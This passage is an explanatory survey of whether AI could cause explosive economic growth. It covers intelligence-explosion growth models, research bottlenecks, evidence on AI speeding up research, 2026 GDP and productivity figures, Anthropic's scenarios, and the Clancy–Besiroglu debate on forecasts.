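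Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives this condition from the semi-endogenous growth model. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given chip can supply, and let $L$ be the total amount of research labour. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. As long as people do the research, $L$ grows only when companies hire. Once AI does it, $L$ equals the stock of chips, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Substituting $L = CA$ gives

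$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This equation has the same form as the one for the loop between output and ideas. The growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises over time if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research during steady growth.

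The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and $\lambda$ is 1.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed if β = 0.5 (return of 2) | Time needed if β = 1.5 (return of 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |
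| All ten together | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the accelerating case, efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months. In the fading case, it keeps rising, but the tenth doubling alone takes decades.

In the equation, every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. But developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that infinite growth is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined automated researchers running on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. But if no new generation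 of chips could take less than six months, speed would keep doubling every six months.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. He describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, settles at a fast but constant rate and finally levels off. This doesn't reassure him, because research that ran ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year even without further acceleration. The model covers only gains in efficiency, which provide more automated researchers but not cleverer ones. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

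### Estimates of the return

For the American economy as a whole, the return to research is about 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used. A loop that depended on ideas alone would quickly fade with a return that low. Sceptics have further evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, points out that the world has already added a great many researchers. It also notes that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, now takes 18 times as much research as in 1971.

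The chip figures support the case for acceleration. An eighteenfold increase in research is a little over four doublings, and over the same decades the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling of research therefore yielded about five doublings of transistors, a return far above the threshold. But chip research also needs factories and physical tests, which AI can't copy the way it copies software.

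Forethought, a research group that has published much of Davidson's later work, considers three loops separately in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*. It estimates a probability of about 50% that better software would be enough to keep progress accelerating, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These figures are the group's own judgements. The two chip loops have better odds but are likely to be slower, because they require building factories.

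The software loop gets most of the attention because it could run on existing chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies a return above 1. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a return of almost exactly 1. It counts the chips used for experiments as well as the researchers, and finds that efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.

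Even a return above 1 might not hold if research increased suddenly. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines how much research can be done at once. Companies added researchers gradually in the past, so each group could build on earlier results. A million automated researchers who started on the same day would have to work in parallel, but many experiments make sense only after others have finished.

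The simple model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI can do only some research tasks. Progress in efficiency gives AI more labour for those tasks, while progress in capability reduces the share that only people can do. The loop accelerates only if both returns are above 1:

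$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

For each 1% rise in the level of AI technology, efficiency rises by $\eta$% and the share of research tasks that only humans can do falls by $\mu$%. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, here applies to research tasks. A shortage of automated labour limits research if efficiency rises too slowly, and the remaining human tasks limit it if their share falls too slowly.

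Tadepalli estimates AI's capability from how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He gets a return of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, and the ranges of uncertainty for both extend well below 1. He ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the loop accelerated in 49% of the runs. This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop accelerated in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

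Tadepalli uses a $\sigma$ of 0.61. Lowering it to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the economy as a whole, would reduce the return to capability from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still enough for acceleration. However, his model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new systems, so the true chance of acceleration could be lower than 49%.

### Help from other fields

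A feedback loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can do so if other fields reinforce it. Davidson and colleagues, including the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, model research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

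In an invented example with two fields, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of software improvement by 0.6% and the pace of chip improvement by 0.5%. A 1% improvement in chips raises the pace of chip improvement by 0.6% and the pace of software improvement by 0.5%. Growth in a field accelerates only if a 1% improvement raises the pace by more than 1%, so growth in either field alone would slow. When both fields improve by 1%, the pace in each rises by 1.1% and growth accelerates. This requires each field to help the other. If software helped chips but chips didn't help software, growth in software would slow, and growth in chips would then slow too.

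With many fields, all of these effects form a matrix. Growth becomes explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1. The matrix also includes an economic loop, since discoveries raise output and higher output pays for more chips and research. In money terms, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

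Because the loops add up, growth could explode without AI automating all research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. If that is roughly right, sceptics can't rule out explosive growth just because humans still do most science. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no company had announced achieving by early December 2026. The result also depends on how much progress in one field speeds up progress in others, which is harder to measure than progress within a single field.

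### Research steps that stay slow

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gets much smaller numbers. He had reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. His paper asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if its machines improved. He combines the laboratory's tasks so that those done worst count most, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5 in the weak-link formula. About a third of research spending goes on things other than people's labour.

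If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the laboratory could spend its whole budget on people, and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and equipment such as particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI did only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be just 1.44 times as fast, even with infinite intelligence.

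Speeding research up further requires AI to take over tasks that people now do. If people keep a share $h$ of their present tasks and the machines are infinitely good at everything else, the speed-up is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tfrac{2}{3}h}\right)^{2}$$

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

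Jones's test for transformative AI is a tenfold speed-up, which requires AI to take over slightly more than half of these tasks. He therefore expects the effect to vary by field. AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. It would help much less in drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments.

These figures translate into rough growth rates. Total factor productivity in American private business has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950. If all of that growth came from research, and the economy absorbed new ideas as quickly as researchers produced them, a speed-up of 1.44 times would add about half a percentage point a year, which is also Cowen's forecast. A tenfold speed-up would add almost 11 points.

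The strength of the bottlenecks is uncertain. Jones takes his value for it from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study compared people of different abilities with each other, not with machines. He also notes that in his own work a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists haven't come to understand the economy nearly that much faster. This is good evidence that speeding up one step isn't enough, but weaker evidence about a system that could also choose the question and interpret the answer.

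*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts Jones's emphasis on bottlenecks with the result of Davidson and colleagues. The two are compatible because Jones calculates how far progress would jump at a given level of automation, while Davidson and colleagues let automation keep advancing. This corresponds to moving down the rows of Jones's table. The remaining disagreement is over how fast AI can advance automation in fields where people handle equipment, run trials and wait for results.

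AI could also change which discoveries people look for. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. One possible reason, based on their own model, is that competitors replace new products sooner when AI speeds up invention, so companies may prefer small, safe improvements to risky breakthroughs. But AI can also widen research. After AlphaFold2 began predicting the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose shape had been unknown. Either way, a count of papers is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up science.

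### Limits inside AI companies

AI research is mostly computer work, so it should be one of the easier fields to automate. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless list several inputs that could hold it back. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory work, and 10% for the final training of its models. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. A study of how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

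Data could be another limit, because better models may need examples or feedback that AI can't generate. Research may still need people if AI lacks the judgement to choose promising projects. Some better algorithms work only in larger models, so they won't help much unless the supply of chips keeps growing. The chips also need data centres, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

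These limits could soon end a spurt of progress. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. And if training a model requires two steps and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress would accelerate without extra people or chips if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive, or about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

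Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest point may have been worth more. The calculation also predates the models released in the autumn.

### Signs of faster research

Reported gains from AI tend to shrink as the measure gets closer to research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they estimated their productivity gain at only about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave estimates ranging from 1.4 to 2 times.

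Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's newest model had scored above the trend, which it attributed to more computing power and investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution had replaced other sources of progress or had only recently become large. The October finding is better evidence about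 the overall pace because it rests on a measured trend.

AI has also improved at research judgement, which researchers often describe as their advantage over it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drew conclusions from them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result holds for the much larger experiments that AI companies run, better judgement could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

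In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That estimate conflicts with DeepMind's October finding, unless the companies differ a lot. The combined evidence suggests that the loop was getting stronger in late 2026 but doesn't show that it could sustain itself.

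### What the famous proofs show

The clearest successes of automated research have come in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

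These proofs make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. They also support part of the case for an intelligence explosion, since AI research involves mathematics and programming. But mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, because a computer can check each step of a proof and nobody has to recruit patients or build a prototype. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress stayed slow in messier fields.

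The proofs are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could bring a drug to market or a robot into people's homes. Their direct effect on GDP is also tiny. Mathematicians had long ago worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so proving it didn't suddenly make new products possible. The proofs would matter more for growth if the same abilities led to much better algorithms or to discoveries companies could use.

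### Two different explosions

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish an explosion in AI capability from an explosion in GDP, though people often treat the two as a single event. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at programming and mathematics while remaining poor at work that lacks a quick test of success.

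Ord adds that unlimited computing efficiency wouldn't necessarily make AI better than people at everything. Some scores can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it gets every question of a certain kind right. A graph of AI progress that rises to infinity might therefore mean only that AI had mastered the tasks on the test.

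Even broad capability might not raise GDP quickly. In the weak-link formula, unlimited cognitive labour makes the economy only 19% larger if σ is 0.3. Regulators and customers might also be slow to accept what AI could do. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, yet he also expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

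Economic growth could also become explosive without a rapid rise in AI capability. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument and in GATE, this happens because the number of AI workers grows. A slow research loop would delay the point at which AI could do most human work, but explosive growth could still follow.

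## What adoption and productivity figures show so far

By late 2026, AI's clearest effect on the American economy was companies' spending to build it. Data centres and chips made in the country count towards GDP as soon as someone pays for them, whether or not the AI that runs on them proves useful. Gains from using AI appear only when firms produce more with the same people and equipment. The dispute about explosive growth is mostly about these gains, which are still hard to find in national statistics.

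### Growth from building AI

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that the first estimate showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4%.

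It is hard to say how much of this growth came from AI, because much of the equipment is imported. If an American company buys $1 million worth of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because GDP covers only domestic production. The purchase therefore adds nothing to GDP, although paying American workers to construct the building that houses the servers does add to it.

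In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) ("AI equipment imports lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter") cites one analyst firm's estimate that these imports subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. If both are right, the investment added roughly 1.5 points before imports are subtracted and close to nothing afterward. Kommersant's headline is misleading because importing a server doesn't shrink the economy.

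Chinn's comparison leaves out data centre construction. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) include it, along with power facilities, in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. They find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter as imports rose and fell. Because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, the researchers had to use broad categories that also cover ordinary office computers. Company accounts are no clearer. At Amazon, for example, servers and networking gear make up only about a third of property and equipment.

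AI investment also displaces other investment. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that some firms can't find builders. But he also thinks that AI-driven rises in share prices have encouraged people to spend more. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total effect.

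A building boom raises growth only while spending keeps rising. If domestically produced AI investment rose from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it would add about a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stayed at 2%, it would add almost nothing to growth the next year. The loop in GATE works only if the new chips do enough useful work to pay for still more chips.

### Productivity

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found the clearest signs of AI's economic effects in investment and prices. Demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers.

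Carollo and colleagues also found that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large, lasting gains are likely, because AI is improving quickly, spreading widely and prompting further inventions. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover any change in the autumn.

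Later figures show that productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but only to about its postwar average. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rate had been 2.1% in the second quarter, and quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Over the whole year productivity grew by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

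In September, the Harvard economist Jason Furman said that total factor productivity, which accounts for equipment as well as labor, hadn't really risen. He was speaking with Peter McCrory of Anthropic, according to Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* ("Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to AI's future"). McCrory answered that productivity was growing faster in the parts of the economy that use AI most. Soto and colleagues see the same difference between industries, but the trends have been fairly steady over time, so productivity in information and finance may tend to grow faster with or without AI.

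### How much work people do with AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely, depending on who is surveyed and what they are asked. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI by the Census Bureau's count, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). In a four-country survey of executives at about the same time, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and its headline figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size.

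The Census figure was still rising in mid-2026, and larger firms were generally more likely to use AI, as Soto and colleagues report. But Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used it only lightly or not at all. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and call adoption widespread but shallow. The executives also perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

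Limited use of AI largely explains the weak productivity figures. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was relevant to tasks making up about 14% of work in mid-2026, and that people used it in about 10% of the cases where they could, or 1.4% of all work. If AI raised productivity by 35–57% in those cases, as they assume, the total gain would be only about half a per cent, or less than 0.2 points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimate of the past year's productivity growth by more than that in a single revision, from the 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. AI could therefore have raised productivity by this much without the gain being visible in the national data.

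### Anthropic's 1.8 points

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that AI models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. The company had Claude estimate, for 100,000 of Claude's conversations, how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

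Anthropic then matched the conversations to a government list of the tasks in each occupation. If $w_i$ is the share of the country's wages that pays for task $i$, and $T_i$ is the time the task takes, the total gain is

$$\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{T_i^{\text{without AI}}}{T_i^{\text{with AI}}}$$

Tasks missing from the sample count as zero. The sum is about 0.18, or 1.8 points a year over ten years. An 80% time saving on tasks that account for about 11% of wages would give the same result.

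The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve, so Anthropic presents it as an exercise, not a forecast. It could be too low, since models have already improved a great deal and the method leaves out new discoveries and changes in how firms are organised. It could also be too high, because it doesn't count the time people spend checking or correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends, and because people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. Controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and in one trial AI slowed people down.

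The formula also assumes that when a task becomes faster, doing more of it is useful. Suppose a teacher spends 10% of her time on lesson plans and AI makes her five times as fast at writing them. The formula gives a 17% gain. But if each class still needs only one plan, she saves 8% of her time and can teach about 9% more classes.

Anthropic tested two of these weaknesses in January 2026. Allowing for tasks at which Claude fails reduced the 1.8 points to 1.2 for its chat service and 1.0 for businesses that build Claude into their own software. Also setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks within a job at 0.5 reduced the estimates to 0.8 and 0.6. Those last two figures equal roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points of TFP growth a year, somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's estimate. McCrory was still using the 1.8 figure in September.

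The cut-off for rare tasks is less prominent but matters even more. The January calculation excludes any task that makes up less than 0.02% of conversations, a threshold Anthropic chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Without it, the estimate rises to about 5 points a year. The data therefore can't establish a precise number, but they suggest that the AI of late 2025 could add noticeably to growth if everyone used it.

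### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues tried to show how different assumptions about AI's abilities and use would affect the whole economy. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The table gives their results for the start of 2030, except for the first row, which follows from the adoption curves in their model.

| | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
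| Share of work affected by AI, start of 2028 | 0 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Share of work affected by AI, start of 2030 | 0 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI's economic impact is roughly like the internet's and hard to see in national data. Growth in the substantial scenario is slightly above the 4–5% that Moll and Imas suggest as a baseline. Even the extreme scenario reaches only about half the rate that defines explosive growth. But the model stops in 2030, leaves out rapid progress in robotics and can't produce a self-sustaining loop between research and automation. AI's help with new ideas adds very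 little in any of the scenarios.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. In the model, their answers imply median growth of 5.3%, which is well above Cowen's forecast but far below the extreme scenario.

All three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026, and nearly all their differences emerge after 2027. Korinek and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of them.

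### What GDP leaves out

AI might also be improving people's lives in ways that GDP doesn't record. If a student stops paying a tutor $50 an hour and gets equally good help from a free chatbot, the student is better off, but GDP falls.

Better or cheaper services cause a related problem. Suppose a law firm charges $500 to review a contract and AI then does the job equally well for $5. If statisticians recognise it as the same service, they record a 99% fall in price and no change in output. But statisticians infer output from revenue in many services, as Soto and colleagues point out, so they could record a large fall in output instead.

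Once contract reviews cost almost nothing, doubling their number would hardly change GDP, even with perfect statistics. That is a reasonable measure of what one more review is worth, but it doesn't show much about how people benefit from cheap legal advice.

The Stanford economist Phil Trammell questions whether any single number can measure such changes. In Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, he imagines an economy whose only product is horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles GDP, and an infinite number would make GDP infinite, yet the owners would still be worse off than a middle-class American today because no number of horses can replace everything else people now buy. Similarly, GDP could grow very fast because people have much more of what they already have, and a few new products could transform their lives without raising GDP much.

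These problems could easily hide a gain the size of Cowen's half a point, which in a $32 trillion economy is only $160 billion of unrecorded benefits in the first year. They are a much less plausible explanation for why the figures show no explosive growth, since statisticians would have to overlook more than fifty times as much.

### When the forecasts come apart

Ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against explosive growth later, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, and that the chance of ordinary growth in 2026 is 90% if an explosion is coming and 99% if it isn't. Ordinary growth in 2026 should then lower their 30% only to 28%. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of very fast growth soon, such as GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027.

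Some other measures should distinguish between the two views sooner than GDP will. The 2028 and 2030 numbers in the table below come from Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios, but the range for slow GDP growth also includes Moll and Imas's baseline.

| Indicator | If AI spreads gradually | If explosive growth is approaching | When to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected by AI | About 2% | 7% or more | Start of 2028 |
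| Productivity growth in industries that use AI heavily, compared with others | Gap stays near its usual size | Gap widens year after year | 2027–2029 |
| Workers' share of income | Falls by about a point | Falls by around 15 points | 2028–2030 |
| GDP growth | 2–5% | Above 10% and still rising | 2029–2030 |
| Productivity in construction, care and other hands-on work | Little change | Rises quickly as robots spread | From about 2030 |
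| Growth once AI can do 30% of all tasks | Single digits | About 20% or more, as in GATE | Whenever AI gets there |

The share of work affected by AI is likely to give the earliest signal, but no official survey measures it. The Census Bureau's main figure includes a firm that uses AI once every two weeks on the same basis as a firm that depends on it. Better data on how intensively people use AI would therefore help more than another count of firms.

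Income shares are easier to measure, but it is harder to tell what they show about AI. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the share differently from Anthropic, so this figure isn't comparable with the 60% in Anthropic's scenarios. The share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT. However, even the four-point fall in the substantial scenario would nearly match the decline over the four decades after 1980, and a change that fast would be difficult to attribute to the old trend.

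Growth of around 5% in 2030 would make Cowen's forecast look much too low, but it would leave most of the dispute unresolved. Moll and Imas could accept the result, and so could someone who expects an explosion ten years later.

The last row is the most direct test of the theories because it separates AI's abilities from economic growth. Slow growth while AI can do few jobs is consistent with every model in the dispute. If AI could do 30% of all tasks and growth stayed at 3% for several years, slow adoption or weak links would have to be limiting growth much more than GATE assumes. Growth of 20% at that point would be just as hard for Cowen to explain.

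## Forecasting tournaments, bets and market prices

The economic data that could show which view is right are still years away, but people on both sides have already made numerical forecasts, and some have bet money on them. Investors who lend money for ten or thirty years also reveal something about what they expect.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

In the spring of 2023 Matt Clancy, then at Open Philanthropy, debated explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI. Their piece *The Great Inflection?* defined explosive growth as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean income per person growing 20% a year, which would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into ten.

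Besiroglu and Clancy were both considering AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do now. Besiroglu thought there was a 65% chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth, and Clancy thought the chance was 10–20%. Besiroglu also thought it about 80% likely that someone would develop such AI this century, so his overall probability of explosive growth was about 52%. If Clancy had accepted the same 80%, his would have been 8–16%.

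Clancy explained his doubts with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them necessary. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the people who did them move to the others. Each remaining task then gets 1% more workers. But inventions get harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. The two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century.

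Growth accelerates in this model only if automation speeds up or becomes complete. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, for example, growth would reach 20% after about 24 years, with people still doing 8% of the tasks. That assumes the work gets only 1% harder each year, but its difficulty would probably rise faster once progress sped up.

Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely need faster or complete automation, and he expected both. He argued that sceptics had to show that AI could never do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more. Even then, he thought, automating the rest could raise output ten- to a hundredfold. The weak-link formula gives a sixteenfold rise if σ is 0.5 and all the displaced workers and machines move to the remaining quarter of the economy. A hundredfold rise needs a σ of about 0.7. A sixteenfold rise would mean growth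 of about 20% a year if it took 15 years, but less than 3% a year if it took a century. People who agreed about which tasks AI could eventually do could therefore still disagree about growth if they expected AI to take over those tasks at different speeds.

Clancy thought the past was evidence for the slower pace. Machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and rising wages had given companies more and more reason to automate the remaining work, yet growth had stayed steady. Besiroglu answered that each earlier machine had automated only a small part of production, and that engineers had to reorganise the rest around it. With AI, he argued, computing power could replace much of the engineers' ingenuity, and companies could buy more computing power far faster than they could train engineers. The computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling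 every six months. Clancy pointed out that this had not yet raised economic growth.

Clancy's best guess was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down. Many were like the obstacles Cowen and Dourado describe, but he added others. A robot might have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice, because the necessary data come only from doing the job. Crops take time to grow, and people have limited time to watch films. Some uses of AI would also cancel out, as when rival advertisers each use it to win the other's customers. Clancy didn't think any one of these bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth, but he thought that together they would.

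Besiroglu replied that a world with a thousand times more research effort would find ways around many delays. Engineers could launch dozens of different rockets at once instead of waiting for each one to fail before designing the next. Better-planned experiments and detailed simulations could save more time. He also doubted that any raw material would hold back the whole economy. To do so, a material would have to be vital, very hard to replace and so scarce that nobody could increase the supply tenfold.

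Clancy found these answers speculative. He accepted that explosive growth was possible if enough of them proved right, but suspected that it would not happen in most possible futures. His own argument is hard to test, because solving one bottleneck leaves the others. It also depends on the bottlenecks being fairly separate, which Erdil and Besiroglu dispute.

Clancy also linked his doubts about growth forecasts to his doubts about AI. He didn't believe that reasoning and mathematical models could reveal much about a situation so far outside historical experience. If he was right, a technology that supplies vastly more reasoning might also change the world less than people expect. This may be the deepest disagreement in the debate, since it concerns how much intelligence can achieve without new data.

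Besiroglu concluded that any probability from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy's estimate was just outside that range. Clancy suggested that they talk again once income per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

### The 2022 tournament

A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested whether debate could bring such forecasts closer together. Clancy describes its tournament in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). They estimated the probabilities of dozens of events, including the world economy growing by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. This condition is easier to meet than Clancy and Besiroglu's, because one exceptional year would be enough.

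Participants had to explain their reasoning, and each group read the other's arguments. They could also earn rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand those arguments.

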